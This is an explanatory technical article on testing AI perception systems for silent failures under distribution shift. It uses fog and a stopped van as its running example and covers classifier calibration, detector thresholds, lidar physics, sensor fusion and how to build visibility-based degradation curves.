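# Testing AI perception systems for silent failures under distribution shift

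## What a silent failure is

A silent failure occurs when a perception model gives a wrong output or misses an object without any warning. Perception models are trained to turn sensor data into objects, classes, positions or a labelled image. Cars with driver assistance use them to find other vehicles, drones use them to avoid obstacles, and researchers are adapting them to read medical scans. All of them make mistakes, even in good conditions. Engineers can plan for a mistake that comes with a warning, because the car can slow down or the driver can take over. After a silent failure, the car carries on as before because nothing alerts the driver or the software to the mistake.

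In this example, a car with a camera behind its windscreen is driving on a country road in daylight. A van has stopped in the lane ahead, and the fog between them thickens as the car approaches.

### From the picture to the brakes

*Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025) uses a model of autonomous systems with four stages: sense, understand, decide and act. In a self-driving car with this design, the camera produces a grid of colour values many times a second. The perception model turns each grid into a short list of statements such as "van, 60 metres ahead, own lane". Software called the planner uses only this list, not the image, to predict what will happen next and choose the car's path. Controllers then brake and steer.

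*An Investigation of Visual Foundation Models Robustness* (Gupta and Passerone, 2025) lists object detection, image classification, segmentation, pose estimation and motion tracking among the jobs perception models do. Detection matters most for the van. The model draws a box around each thing it finds and assigns it a class, such as "van" or "pedestrian". Segmentation labels every pixel as road, vehicle, sky and so on. Some cars also carry lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses, or radar, which does so with radio waves.

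During training, the model learns how to turn the grid into the list. Developers show it many labelled pictures and adjust its internal numbers until its outputs match the labels. This fixes which classes the model can name and which patterns of pixels count as evidence for each. In most products, the numbers then stay the same until the next software update. Fog changes the picture but not the numbers, so the model runs the same arithmetic on a greyer grid. It always produces a list, even if the list is empty.

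Each box normally carries a confidence score, the model's own rating of how reliable the box is, usually between 0 and 1. A detector proposes many candidate boxes, most of them worthless, and a threshold removes those with low scores. The usual threshold depends on the type of detector. *A Unified Evaluation Framework of Physical Adversarial Robustness* (Liang, Luo and Yuan, 2026) uses 0.5 for detectors with a fixed list of classes and 0.3 for detectors that accept any class name as text. Raising the threshold removes phantom vehicles but also some real ones.

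Suppose the van scores 0.92 in clear air, 0.71 in light fog and 0.46 in dense fog, with the threshold at 0.5. In dense fog the van drops off the list, and the planner receives an empty lane, just as it would if there were no van. *Evaluating the Robustness of Anti-UAV Detection under Controlled Fog Degradation* (2026), a paper on detecting drones, describes the same mechanism, in which fog lowers the contrast between target and background until the detection falls below the threshold and disappears. The model's score fell as the picture got worse, but the threshold removed that sign of trouble from the output.

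Some newer models give the planner no score. A vision-language model takes a picture and a written request and answers in text, and it may return only coordinates for the van's position. Liang and colleagues point out that correct and incorrect boxes then reach the planner in the same form.

The names for the kinds of error also come from that paper, which is about printed patches that hide people from detectors. Omission means missing the object altogether. Displacement means putting it in the wrong place, for instance in the next lane. Substitution in fog means mistaking the object for something else, such as a road sign, though in the patch experiments it had the narrower meaning of a box around the patch. Liang and colleagues regard omission as the only one of these errors that a downstream system can detect. That is plausible in their set-up, where every picture contains exactly one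 person and the task is to find that person. It is much less plausible on a road, because an empty lane is the planner's usual input.

### Familiar things that look different, and unfamiliar things

The foggy van is a case of distribution shift, which is a difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it receives in use. "Distribution" here means how often each kind of picture appears. If the training set has thousands of vans in sunshine and only a handful in fog, the mix of pictures on a foggy morning will be very different from the mix in training.

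In this case the shift changes only how a familiar thing looks, so the correct label for the van is the same as in clear air. This is called covariate shift. Hodge and colleagues give the example of a model that learns from daytime images and then has to work at night. The causes they list also include more rain or fog than the designers anticipated, and faults in the machine itself, such as a camera that produces blurred images or a worn mounting that vibrates. New equipment can have a similar effect even when nothing is broken. *Understanding Silent Failures in Medical Image Classification* (Bungert, Kobelke and Jaeger, 2023) covers several shifts, including the move to a new hospital with different scanners and protocols.

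Semantic shift is a separate problem, in which unfamiliar kinds of objects appear. *Out-of-distribution detection in 3D applications* (2025) gives the example of a kangaroo, which a model may never have encountered in training because driving datasets typically contain common urban objects such as cars and pedestrians. A detector with a fixed list of classes then has no correct label for the kangaroo. It can either miss the animal or label it as one of the classes on its list.

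The difference matters for testing because fog has a scale. A tester can thicken the fog in a scene by known amounts and still know the right answer at every step, because the van stays the same. There is no comparable scale for changing a van into a kangaroo. A test on a physical scale can therefore cover changes in appearance, but even a perfect result would not show how the system handles unfamiliar objects. Some shifts fall in between, such as unseen variants of a known disease, which Bungert and colleagues treat as a separate type. The equivalent on the road might be a van lying on its side.

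Not every shift is harmful. Thin haze changes nearly every pixel in an image but may not change the system's output. For this reason, *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts* (2021) separates harmful shifts from benign ones by testing whether the model's performance has become significantly worse. Detecting that an image is unusual therefore does not show that the output is wrong.

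A system's operational design domain is the set of conditions in which it is declared fit to operate. Staying within those conditions lowers the risk of a silent failure but does not eliminate it. Hodge and colleagues stress that nobody can assume the safety guarantees hold outside the domain, but they also describe gaps inside it, where the training data were too thin or the model failed to learn what the data contained. For example, a maker could declare a car fit for light fog but have trained it on very few examples of stopped vans in light fog.

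### Right or wrong, with or without a warning

A warning is any signal to a named recipient, from the model or a separate monitor, that the output should not be relied on. The recipient may be a driver, a planner or a remote operator. The signal may be a chime and a message on the dashboard, or a flag sent to the planner with the list. A vision-language model can also warn by declining to answer. *How Murky Before a VLM Knows It Cannot See?* (Fauzan and Surya, 2026) gives models the option of replying that the image is too unclear to decide. A low confidence score counts as a warning only if it reaches a recipient that treats it as one.

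The output is either right or wrong, and a warning either comes or does not, which gives four outcomes.

| Output | Warning | In the fog scene |
|---|---|---|
| Right | No | The van is on the list, in the right place, and the car brakes. |
| Right | Yes | The van is on the list, in the right place, but the car tells the driver not to rely on the system. This is a false alarm. |
| Wrong | Yes | The van is missing from the list, but a monitor has told the planner that the camera picture is unreliable, and the car slows down. |
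| Wrong | No | The van is missing from the list, nobody receives a signal, and the car holds its speed. This is a silent failure. |

Tests for silent failures also have to count false alarms. A system that warned all the time would never fail silently, but it would be useless because drivers would learn to ignore it or switch it off. Any claim that a new monitor has reduced silent failures should include the number of false alarms it caused.

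The table does not specify who the warning is for, and papers define "silent failure" differently. Bungert and colleagues define it as an incorrect prediction with a high confidence score, so their definition depends on the model's own output. Mole, Pekkanen and colleagues (2020), in *Predicting takeover response to silent automated vehicle failures*, study drivers and call a failure silent when the vehicle gives the driver no explicit alert. The same event can be silent under one definition but not the other. Suppose the van scores 0.46, the threshold removes it, and the car's computer writes the score to a log file. An engineer who later reads the log will find a low score and may conclude that the model had detected its own difficulty, even though the driver received no alert.

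Whether a failure is silent depends on the intended recipient of the warning. A value in a log file does not warn a driver, and Mole and colleagues note that a purely visual alert is in effect silent when the icon lies outside the driver's current field of view. NHTSA, the US road safety regulator, is investigating crashes in which Tesla's system gave drivers late warnings of poor visibility or no warning. Its *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026) makes a similar distinction by listing "Non-Driver Facing" alerts separately from visual and audible ones. In a car without a driver, the recipient would be the planner or a remote operator, so the same log entry would have to be judged again. Testers should name the recipient before a test starts, because otherwise two teams can examine the same drive and report opposite results.

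### The degradation curve

Suppose a tester runs the van scene twice, in clear air and in dense fog, and the model finds the van only in clear air. The tester now knows that the model starts to fail somewhere between the two, but not whether it fails in a light mist that drivers meet every week or only in fog that closes roads.

A degradation curve plots performance against a measured physical quantity. For fog, a natural choice is meteorological visibility, the distance at which contrast falls to 5% of its clear-air value. *FogDrive* (2026), a synthetic driving dataset that uses this definition, supplies each camera and lidar frame in clear air and at visibilities of roughly 165, 100 and 50 metres. Plotting the share of stopped vehicles that the model finds against visibility shows whether performance declines gradually or holds steady and then collapses, and at what visibility this happens.

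Most robustness benchmarks instead use their own severity scales. ImageNet-C, for example, contains photographs distorted by noise, blur, weather effects and digital artefacts at severity levels from 1 to 5. Fauzan and Surya object that such levels have no physical units, and that a 3 in one software library is not comparable with a 3 in another. The levels are still good enough for ranking models on the same set of pictures. They are of little help in deciding whether a car may drive on a particular morning, because roadside sensors measure visibility in metres and no instrument measures severity levels.

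Simulated fog can have the same visibility as real fog but lack the droplets on the lens or the glow around headlights. Plotting visibility in metres still lets someone test the model in real fog of the same visibility and see whether it performs as the curve predicts.

The question is therefore whether curves tied to physical quantities can show where a model begins to fail, and whether its warnings begin there too. Fauzan and Surya ask much the same question about vision-language models. Answering it requires recording both errors and warnings at each visibility and matching them scene by scene, because the totals can match even when every failure is silent. If the model misses the van in three of ten scenes at a certain visibility and the system warns in three of the ten, all three warnings may have come in scenes where the model found the van, leaving all three misses silent.

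To run such a test, the tester first chooses a physical scale, such as fog density, and obtains sensor data showing the same scenes in clear air and at known points on the scale. The tester then measures errors and warnings along the scale and checks the results against recordings from real conditions. Finally, the tester sets a pass mark and judges a deployed system against it.

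## How perception models fail without warning

The simplest perception model to examine is a classifier, which takes a picture and chooses one class from a fixed list. It gives one answer with one score, so it can fail silently in only one way, by giving a wrong answer with a high score.

### Confidence scores in classifiers

Just before it answers, a classifier computes one number for each class, called a logit. A higher logit means stronger evidence for that class. The softmax function then turns the logits into confidence scores:

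$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{e^{z_1} + e^{z_2} + \dots + e^{z_K}}$$

Here $z_i$ is the logit for class $i$, $K$ is the number of classes and $p_i$ is the score for class $i$. The denominator sums over all the classes, so the scores always total 100%.

Suppose the classes are van, road sign and pedestrian, and a clear picture of a van gives logits of 4, 1 and 0. The exponentials are 54.6, 2.7 and 1, which add up to 58.3, so the van's score is 54.6 / 58.3, or 94%. If fog swaps the first two logits, the road sign gets 94% instead, and nobody can tell from the score alone that the answer is now wrong.

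The formula also discards the overall level of the logits, because the scores depend only on the differences between them. Logits of -6, -9 and -10 give the same three scores as 4, 1 and 0, although they indicate weak evidence for every class. Unless the developers add a class for "none of these", the scores for the known classes always add up to 100%, even when the picture shows something outside those classes, such as a kangaroo.

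Fog might bring the logits closer together instead of swapping them. If they became 1.5, 1 and 0, the van's score would fall to 55%. The formula allows both outcomes, so testers have to measure whether a classifier fails silently in fog.

Early tests showed that classifiers can be highly confident about inputs that contain nothing recognisable. Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2014), in *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*, searched for images that people could not recognise but classifiers labelled with high confidence, and found some labelled with 99.99% confidence. Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, found an average confidence of 91% without a search, by feeding random noise to a classifier of handwritten digits. They wrote that classifiers "often fail silently", and attributed this partly to the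 exponential in the softmax function, which turns small additions to a logit into large changes in the score.

The same paper has a more hopeful result on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. Wrong answers had an average score of 80%, but a randomly chosen right answer scored higher than a randomly chosen wrong one 93% of the time. A lower score therefore indicated a higher risk of error, even though a score of 80% did not mean an 80% chance of being right.

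*Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) gives a mathematical reason for overconfidence. ReLU networks use units that pass on positive numbers and replace negative ones with zero. Such a network divides all possible inputs into a finite number of regions, and within each region the logits change linearly with the input. An input multiplied by an ever larger factor eventually enters a region and stays there. From then on, the gaps between the logits grow linearly with the factor. Doubling the logits in the van example to 8, 2 and 0 raises the top score from 94% to 99.7%, and further scaling brings it arbitrarily close to 100%. Under a mild condition on the network, scaling has this effect on almost every starting input.

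Hein and colleagues say that the theorem does not directly apply to images, because pixel values have a maximum and a picture cannot be scaled up forever. They still tested the idea on images by scaling up random noise and then forcing the values back into the valid range. Each of four classifiers gave more than 98% of the resulting pictures a confidence above 95%. Fog instead pulls pixel values together towards a uniform grey, so the theorem does not cover the foggy van. *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks* (2023) proves that an extra class can keep confidence down far from the training data, but this result does not cover the van either.

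Studies that damage pictures gradually and check calibration, the match between scores and results, are more relevant to fog. If a classifier is well calibrated, about 80% of the answers it scores at 80% are right. The usual measure, expected calibration error, groups answers by score and averages the gap between the score and the share of right answers. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2017) reported that calibration had worsened even as networks made fewer mistakes. It recommended temperature scaling, which divides every logit by the same constant. Dividing by 2 lowers the van's 94% to 74%, but it lowers the road sign's 94% by the same amount when fog has swapped the logits.

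Developers normally choose that constant using clean images. Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019), in *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, applied 16 kinds of distortion at five strengths and found that accuracy and calibration both declined as the distortion grew, with or without temperature scaling. For satellite images with simulated cloud, *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) measured a calibration error of 0.400 before temperature scaling and 0.403 after. *Target-Agnostic Calibration under Distribution Shift with Frequency-Aware Gradient Rectification* (2025) proposes that calibration suffers because networks use fine visual detail, which a shift mostly alters, as a shortcut to very confident answers.

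In *Beyond Overconfidence*, Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner (2025) found that three newer image classifiers, ConvNeXt, EVA and BEiT, were underconfident on ordinary pictures. As distortion reduced their accuracy, their calibration error fell because accuracy moved closer to their low confidence scores. Adjusting the scores on clean pictures removed this underconfidence, and at the highest severity of distortion, EVA's calibration error was 0.034 higher with temperature scaling than with no adjustment. Distortion still tended to raise confidence relative to accuracy in every type of model, so the newer ones differ mainly in starting out underconfident, which is safer. A tester therefore cannot assume that a model will be overconfident in fog, or that a good result in clear air will hold there.

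### Missed objects in detectors

A detector has to reject most of its candidate boxes. Some designs include "background" among the classes, and others score each class separately so that all the scores can be low. Either way, the detector can return no label, which a plain classifier cannot do.

Suppose a detector gives a cyclist a score of 0.62 in clear air and discards any box that scores below 0.40. In fog the score falls to 0.31, so the detector discards the box and the output shows an empty road. When a classifier mistakes a van for a road sign, a monitor can examine the score attached to that answer, but it has no score to examine for the cyclist because the output doesn't include one.

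The average of the remaining scores can even rise. If two cars in the same scene score 0.95 and 0.90 in clear air and the cyclist scores 0.62, the average is 0.82. In fog, the cars fall to 0.85 and 0.81 and the cyclist is no longer detected, so the average is 0.83. All three scores fell, but a monitor that tracked the average would show a slight improvement.

Lowering the threshold would restore the cyclist's box but also let through many false ones. *Cost-Sensitive Uncertainty-Based Failure Recognition for Object Detection* (2024) points out that the scores of correct and false detections overlap considerably, so any rule that discards doubtful boxes also discards some correct ones, and the objects in them are missed.

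The discarded boxes may still be a clue that the detector missed an object. *A Trustworthiness Score to Evaluate DNN Predictions* (2023) adds up the area of all the boxes below the threshold and marks the frame as suspicious if the total is large. The paper presents the link between these boxes and missed objects as speculation. The method also depends on the detector having proposed a box around the cyclist, which it may not have done. In *What's in the Black Box?* (2022), Miller, Moghadam and colleagues identified five ways a component inside a detector can cause a missed object. How often each occurred differed significantly between standard test images and images from working robots. A monitor that catches most misses on a benchmark may therefore be checking for the wrong kinds of failure on a vehicle.

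Common performance measures do not solve the problem either. Mean average precision (mAP), the standard accuracy measure for detectors, rises when a detector finds more of the objects and when more of its boxes are right. This section reports it on a scale from 0 to 100. *Probabilistic Object Detection* (2018) introduced an alternative that also rewards a detector for expressing its uncertainty well. In experiments with missed objects, the new measure responded just as mAP did. It can reward well-expressed uncertainty about a box only if the detector has produced that box.

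### Lost and false returns in lidar

Lidar loses objects before the perception model receives any data. The sensor sends out a laser pulse and times its reflection. The round trip to a van 60 metres away takes 0.4 microseconds. The receiver detects peaks in the returning light and outputs a point at the distance that matches each peak. In most systems the perception model receives only these points.

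Fog droplets remove light from the pulse on the way out and back, so the van's peak shrinks. The droplets also reflect some light straight to the sensor, which creates a false peak at the wrong distance, as *Fog Simulation on Real LiDAR Point Clouds for 3D Object Detection* (2021) explains. If the false peak is stronger than the van's, the van loses a point and a phantom point appears in front of it. *A Data Efficiency Study of Synthetic Fog for Object Detection* (2026) simulates this by shifting the point to the closer range where the fog reflects most strongly.

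Many lidars report more than one peak for each pulse, which helps in thin fog. But typical sensors report only the two or three strongest peaks, according to *Fog-FWL* (2026), a dataset that keeps the full signal so researchers can look for weaker ones. In dense fog, the van's reflection is often missing from the reported points, and training on those points cannot recover it.

Sometimes the sensor finds no peak, just as it would if the pulse had gone into open sky. Software that treats a missing point as free space will then treat the lane as clear even though the van is there. Filters that remove fog points can make this worse. They don't recover the van, and they delete the phantom, which was the only sign that something had interfered with the pulse.

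Measurements with a real sensor agree with this account. *What happens to a ToF LiDAR in fog?* (2020) recorded boards, traffic signs and a dummy, and found stray points in the air and gaps where parts of the boards should have been. Distance errors were larger in thicker fog, at greater distances, and for surfaces that reflect less light. A dark van is therefore likely to disappear sooner than a reflective road sign beside it.

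In fog, false lidar points appear mostly where the view is open. In real recordings included in the 2021 fog simulation paper, pulses that hit a solid object at moderate range produced few false points, while pulses with nothing nearby to hit produced many. On an empty stretch of road, the false points therefore appear directly ahead of the car. *First-principles Based 3D Virtual Simulation Testing for Discovering SOTIF Corner Cases* (2024) found that simulated fog shortened a lidar detector's range and eventually caused it to report nonexistent cars and pedestrians close to the vehicle. A phantom pedestrian can cause hard braking on a fast road. A false detection without a warning is also a silent failure, and a test that counts only missed objects would overlook it.

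### How tracking and sensor fusion can hide a loss

The tracker, which runs after the detector, can mask the loss of an object. It follows each object from frame to frame, and if a detection disappears, it usually keeps the object for a short time and estimates its position from its last measured speed. This is sensible when a passing lorry briefly hides a car, but in fog the detector may not pick up the object again.

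Suppose the car ahead is travelling at 20 metres per second when the camera's detector loses it, and its driver immediately brakes at 6 metres per second squared. The tracker places the car 3 metres too far away after one second and 12 metres too far after two. The planner receives a normal-looking box throughout, unless the software marks it as a prediction. If the lost vehicle is a stopped van instead, the predicted position stays correct until the tracker deletes the van's track. A tester who looks only at the final list of objects would count the van as found in those frames, although the detector had already lost it.

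Sensor fusion combines cameras with lidar or radar in the hope that one sensor will make up for another. *Can BEV Perception Gracefully Degrade under Sensor Failures?* (Zhang, Wang and Zuo, 2026) tested this on detectors that merge camera and lidar data into a single map seen from above. One of them, BEVFusion-MIT, scored 66.9 mAP with all its sensors and 56.2 without camera images. Without lidar it scored 0.0, although every camera was still working. Six other fusion detectors scored 0.0 or 0.1 without lidar. A camera-only detector in the same study scored 32.6, so the images still contained plenty of information.

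Zhang and colleagues attribute the collapse partly to training, which had taught the detectors to depend on lidar. Bad lidar data then corrupted the shared map and obscured what the cameras had found. Their design adds an image-only path and is trained with one sensor sometimes missing, which raised the score without lidar to between 32.8 and 34.7. A number in the design controls how it mixes two versions of the camera data, and this number falls from 0.81 to about 0.49 when lidar disappears. Zhang and colleagues say the number is not a calibrated estimate of whether the lidar is reliable, so it is not a ready-made warning.

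Fog did much less damage than a complete loss of lidar. Across five levels of simulated fog, BEVFusion-MIT's score fell from 65.6 to 50.0. But fog may be harder to detect. When a lidar fails completely, the data stop arriving, which simple software can detect. In fog, the data keep arriving, but with fewer and fewer useful points. The study measured accuracy, not warnings, so it does not show how many of these failures would be silent.

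### Driving models that explain themselves

Some recent driving models go from camera images to a planned path in one step and also write a sentence explaining the plan. If a model wrote "fog is hiding the road ahead", the explanation could serve as a warning. In *Lost in Fog*, Priyadershi and Frtunikj (2026) tested one such model, Alpamayo R1, which has 10 billion parameters and plans 64 points covering the next 6.4 seconds.

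The researchers ran the driving model on 1,996 recorded scenes, first with the original images and then with eight kinds of artificial damage: four strengths of random noise, a darker and a brighter version, and two levels of fog. This made about 18,000 runs in total. For each run, they measured the average distance between the planned path and the path the car actually took. They also compared the path and explanation from each damaged version with those from the original images.

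| Condition | Average error | Explanation changed | Path moved by more than 5 m in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original images | 2.00 m | – | – |
| Light fog (about 500 m visibility) | 2.06 m | 16.9% | 18.1% |
| Heavy fog (about 100 m visibility) | 2.09 m | 33.8% | 47.3% |
| Dark (40% of original brightness) | 2.06 m | 39.0% | 51.7% |
| Strongest noise | 2.30 m | 52.7% | 70.6% |

The model's explanations sounded equally certain for good and damaged images. It used phrases such as "since the lane ahead is clear" for both, so a reader could not have detected the damage from the wording alone. In one case, the model explained from the good images that it was keeping its distance from the vehicle directly ahead. Under the strongest noise, it explained that it was staying in its lane because nothing needed its attention. This finding comes from reading the explanations, and the paper does not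 measure their tone.

Comparing the two sentences, however, does reveal a problem. When the explanation stayed the same, the path moved by 4.1 metres on average, and when it changed, the path moved by 21.8 metres. These figures combine the differences at all 64 points (the square root of the sum of their squares), so a path that drifted away steadily and reached a total of 5 metres would end only about one metre from the original. Priyadershi and Frtunikj associate a total above 5 metres with crossing several lanes at motorway speed, which is too strong a reading. A path that moved is also not necessarily worse. In heavy fog, almost half the paths moved by more than 5 metres in total, yet the average error rose by only 9 centimetres.

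Priyadershi and Frtunikj then used a change in the explanation as an alarm for paths that had moved by more than 5 metres. In light fog, the alarm caught 76.5% of these paths and gave false alarms in 3.7% of the other cases. In heavy fog, where a driver would need it more, it caught 60.0% and gave false alarms in 10.2% of the other cases.

They also argue that explanations can show a shift early. In the dark images, 39% of the explanations changed, while the average error rose by only 0.05 metres, which was not statistically significant. They suggest the error stayed low because the model also receives the car's recent movement, which keeps the path roughly right for a while, much as a tracker does. But about half of the paths in the dark had already moved by more than 5 metres, so the explanations changing before the average error did is weaker evidence of an early warning than it first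 appears.

A car on the road could not use this alarm as it stands, because it has no clean copy of the foggy picture for comparison. Priyadershi and Frtunikj suggest comparing explanations from one frame to the next, but they have not yet tested this. In a test that uses clear and degraded versions of the same scene, recording whether the explanation changes takes little extra work.

### Omission, displacement and substitution

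A model that fails to find an object may give no box or put one in the wrong place. Liang and colleagues compared six detectors with five vision-language models and found that the type of failure is closely linked to how the model produces its boxes. They made the models fail by digitally adding patches, which are coloured squares, over the middle of a person's body in the pictures. The patches were also suitable for printing on clothes.

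For each model, Liang and colleagues designed a patch to suppress the model's box around the person. To exclude errors that any covering would cause, they kept only the pictures in which the model still found the person behind a plain grey patch. The table gives the three kinds of error for four of the models, as percentages of those pictures. Substitution here means a box around the patch, and displacement means a box on neither the person nor the patch. In fog, substitution would mean that the model took the person for something else, which this test did not measure. The familiar pictures come from the same collections used to design the patches, and the street pictures come from a moving Waymo car.

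| Model | What produces a box | Familiar pictures: omission / displacement / substitution | Street pictures: omission / displacement / substitution |
|---|---|---|---|
| YOLO11s (detector) | A score above the threshold | 72.8 / 5.5 / 0.0 | 81.5 / 4.6 / 0.0 |
| GDINO-Tiny (detector that accepts text) | A match between a region and a word | 49.4 / 10.8 / 3.4 | 8.8 / 36.7 / 16.6 |
| InternVL3-2B (vision-language model) | A special marker that opens a box | 56.7 / 1.0 / 0.0 | 4.6 / 29.5 / 1.3 |
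| Qwen3-VL-2B (vision-language model) | Coordinates written as ordinary text | 0.0 / 18.7 / 1.5 | 0.0 / 38.8 / 0.9 |

YOLO11s and InternVL3-2B each have a single step that determines whether a box appears, and if the patch blocks that step, the box disappears. Qwen3-VL-2B has no such step and writes coordinates whether or not it can find the person, so the patch can only move the box. The wording of the request can also affect whether a box appears. MiniCPM-V 4.6, another model that writes coordinates as text, left out the box in fewer than 1% of the pictures with its original request and in 7% to 9% with other wordings.

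In the street pictures, GDINO-Tiny and InternVL3-2B mostly stopped missing the person and put the box in the wrong place instead. InternVL3-2B's total error rate fell from 57.7% to 35.4%, but a misplaced box is harder to recognise as an error than a missing one. InternVL3-2B's result also comes from a small and fairly easy group of pictures, because the model found only 27.6% of the pedestrians in the street set even without a patch.

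These percentages may not carry over to fog. Each patch was optimised to suppress one particular model's box, which favours omission wherever a single step can remove the box. Fog is not optimised against any model, and it weakens the whole image, including the background. The reason Qwen3-VL-2B never left out a box does not depend on patches, so it could well hold in fog too, but that would need a separate test.

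An omission was easy to notice in this test because an empty answer contradicted the request to find a person. When a detector lists whatever is on the road, an empty list could simply mean that the road is empty. The planner could detect that the van was missing only if it had other evidence of it, such as a radar echo from the same lane. A tester always has such evidence, because the clear version of the scene shows the van.

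## Choosing a physical scale for the degradation

To report how much fog makes the model stop detecting a vehicle, the tester needs a scale that means the same thing in the laboratory and on the road.

### What a usable scale needs

The degradation scale should use a physical quantity that an instrument can measure without the perception model. If the tester judged the fog by how badly the model performed, plotting performance against fog would be circular. The sensor data should also get steadily worse as the quantity increases, so that each step along the axis makes the input harder. Ideally, the same quantity applies to every sensor on the vehicle, so that camera and lidar results can share an axis. Weather records should include it too, because the manufacturer needs to know how often a car will encounter each level of degradation.

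Visibility meets these conditions well in fog. A transmissometer measures it directly by sending a beam of light across a known length of air and recording the share that arrives. Weather stations and airports report it routinely. Lidar degradation also follows visibility closely. In *Impact of Fog Particles on 1.55 μm Automotive LiDAR Sensor Performance*, Zhan and Northrop (2021) compared a lidar's signal with readings from a separate visibility sensor in a fog chamber and found a correlation of 0.98.

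Driving datasets are less helpful because recordings from real roads typically have no visibility labels. *Context-aware Bayesian Fusion for Multimodal Object Detection* (2026) points this out and uses simulated fog at 75, 50 and 30 metres instead. Because these fog levels are in metres, a tester can put the results on the same axis as those from *FogDrive* (about 165, 100 and 50 metres) or Foggy Cityscapes, an older set of street images with simulated fog (roughly 600, 300 and 150 metres).

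### Visibility and contrast

Fog droplets remove light from a beam, mostly by scattering it in other directions. The extinction coefficient β is the rate of this loss per metre. Each short step dx through the fog removes a fraction β dx of the light that is left, so after d metres the remaining share is

$$t = e^{-\beta d}$$

The droplets also scatter daylight towards the camera, which puts a pale veil over the scene. The usual image model combines the two effects:

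$$I = Jt + A(1-t)$$

Here J is the brightness a pixel would have in clear air, I is its brightness in fog, and A is the brightness of the fog itself.

Suppose a van has a brightness of 60 on the camera's scale from 0 to 255, the road beside it has 100, and the fog has 200. Both the van and that stretch of road are 50 metres away. With an extinction coefficient of 0.03 per metre, t is 0.22, so the van brightens to 169 and the road to 178. The difference between them shrinks from 40 to 9. In fog twice as dense, it shrinks to 2, which ordinary camera noise can easily hide.

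The veil adds the same amount to both surfaces, so it cancels when one brightness is subtracted from the other, leaving only the factor t. Contrast between things at the same distance therefore falls as exp(-βd). Visibility V is the distance at which 5% of it is left:

$$e^{-\beta V} = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad V = \frac{\ln 20}{\beta} \approx \frac{3}{\beta}$$

The 5% threshold is a convention. Some older work uses 2%, which changes the constant from 3 to 3.9. Anyone combining two datasets should therefore compare their extinction coefficients, not just their reported visibilities.

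The image model assumes even daylight throughout the fog. At night, headlamps light the droplets unevenly, so no single value of A describes the veil. A camera curve from daytime fog may therefore not hold at night, even at the same visibility.

### Lidar and radar in the same fog

A lidar pulse crosses the fog twice. The share of the return that survives from an object at distance R is

$$e^{-2\alpha R}$$

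where α is the extinction coefficient at the laser's wavelength. If α equals β, as *FogDrive* assumes, the figures for an object 50 metres away are these:

| Extinction coefficient | Visibility | Camera contrast left at 50 m | Lidar return left at 50 m |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.018 per metre | about 165 m | 41% | 17% |
| 0.03 per metre | 100 m | 22% | 5% |
| 0.06 per metre | 50 m | 5% | 0.25% |

Halving the visibility squares the surviving share, so going from 100 to 50 metres costs the lidar a factor of 20.

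Whether an object disappears also depends on how strong its return was in clear air. As visibility falls, the return weakens smoothly, and the object drops out abruptly once its return is below the minimum the lidar can detect. Suppose a dark van and a reflective road sign are both 50 metres away, and in clear air the van returns 10 times that minimum and the sign returns 1,000 times. At 100 metres' visibility, the van's return falls to half the minimum and the van disappears, while the sign's return is still 50 times the minimum. At 50 metres' visibility, the sign's return is 2.5 times the minimum, so the lidar can still detect it.

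Lidar's range can also be shorter than 50 metres when visibility is 50 metres. In FogDrive's densest fog, the simulated lidar returned almost nothing from beyond about 36 metres. Tests in real fog gave broadly similar results. In *A Benchmark for Lidar Sensors in Fog*, Bijelic, Gruber and Ritter (2019) tested four automotive lidars in a fog chamber. When visibility was below 40 metres, the lidars detected a bright target only at distances well under 25 metres. The target was wet, which may have strengthened its reflection, so Bijelic and colleagues treat these distances as upper limits.

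Using the same coefficient for both sensors is an approximation. In *Light Transmission in Fog* (2019), the French research centre Cerema shone a lamp through fog in a chamber and measured the loss at each wavelength. Near-infrared light, which lidars use, faded faster than visible light. Its coefficient reached 1.5 times that of visible light at a visibility of 15 metres, but stayed below 1.25 times in lighter fog. With a ratio of 1.25, the lidar return from 50 metres at 100 metres' visibility would be 2.4%, about half the figure in the table. The choice of laser matters less, since the coefficients at the two common wavelengths, 905 and 1550 nanometres, differed by under 10%.

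Fog barely affects the 77 GHz radar that many cars carry. How strongly a droplet scatters a wave depends on the droplet's size relative to the wavelength. Fog droplets measure roughly 1 to 40 micrometres, at least as large as a lidar's wavelength, so they scatter the laser light strongly. The radar's wavelength is about 4 millimetres, a hundred times the size of the largest droplets, so its waves pass almost undisturbed. Radar performance plotted against visibility should therefore be nearly flat. If it falls as visibility drops, the tester should suspect that something besides the fog has changed.

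Adding radar does not keep the whole system's score from falling as fog thickens. In FogDrive, adding it to a detector that merges camera and lidar data raised the score in dense fog only from 65.5 to 66.3 mAP. The paper suggests that the radar's narrow field of view and missing signal-strength data limited the benefit.

### From damaged data to missed vehicles

The formulas describe the sensor data, and a model's accuracy need not follow them exactly. In FogDrive's images, accuracy fell with each increase in fog. A detector trained only on clear images scored 69.2 mAP in clear air and 56.1, 45.9 and 27.2 at the three fog levels. It mostly missed vehicles and reported few false ones, with recall falling from 62% to 25% and precision from 81% to 69%. A copy trained on dense fog scored 64.7 in that fog. Visibility describes only the fog, so accuracy has to be measured against it separately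 for each model.

The formulas contain only the product of the extinction coefficient and the distance. A van 25 metres away at 50 metres' visibility and a van 50 metres away at 100 metres' visibility therefore both keep 22% of their contrast. The nearer van is still easier to find, because it covers about four times as many pixels. Testers should record the distance to every object and draw separate curves for near and far ones. A single curve would shift whenever the mix of distances changed, even if the model stayed the same.

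### Fogs with the same visibility

Two fogs can remove the same amount of light but have droplets of different sizes. Radiation fog, which forms overnight as the ground cools, has small droplets, mostly 1 to 10 micrometres across. Advection fog, which forms when warm, moist air moves over a cold surface, has larger ones, mostly 10 to 20 micrometres across. If droplet size affects how well a lidar detects objects, visibility alone is not enough to place a result on the degradation scale.

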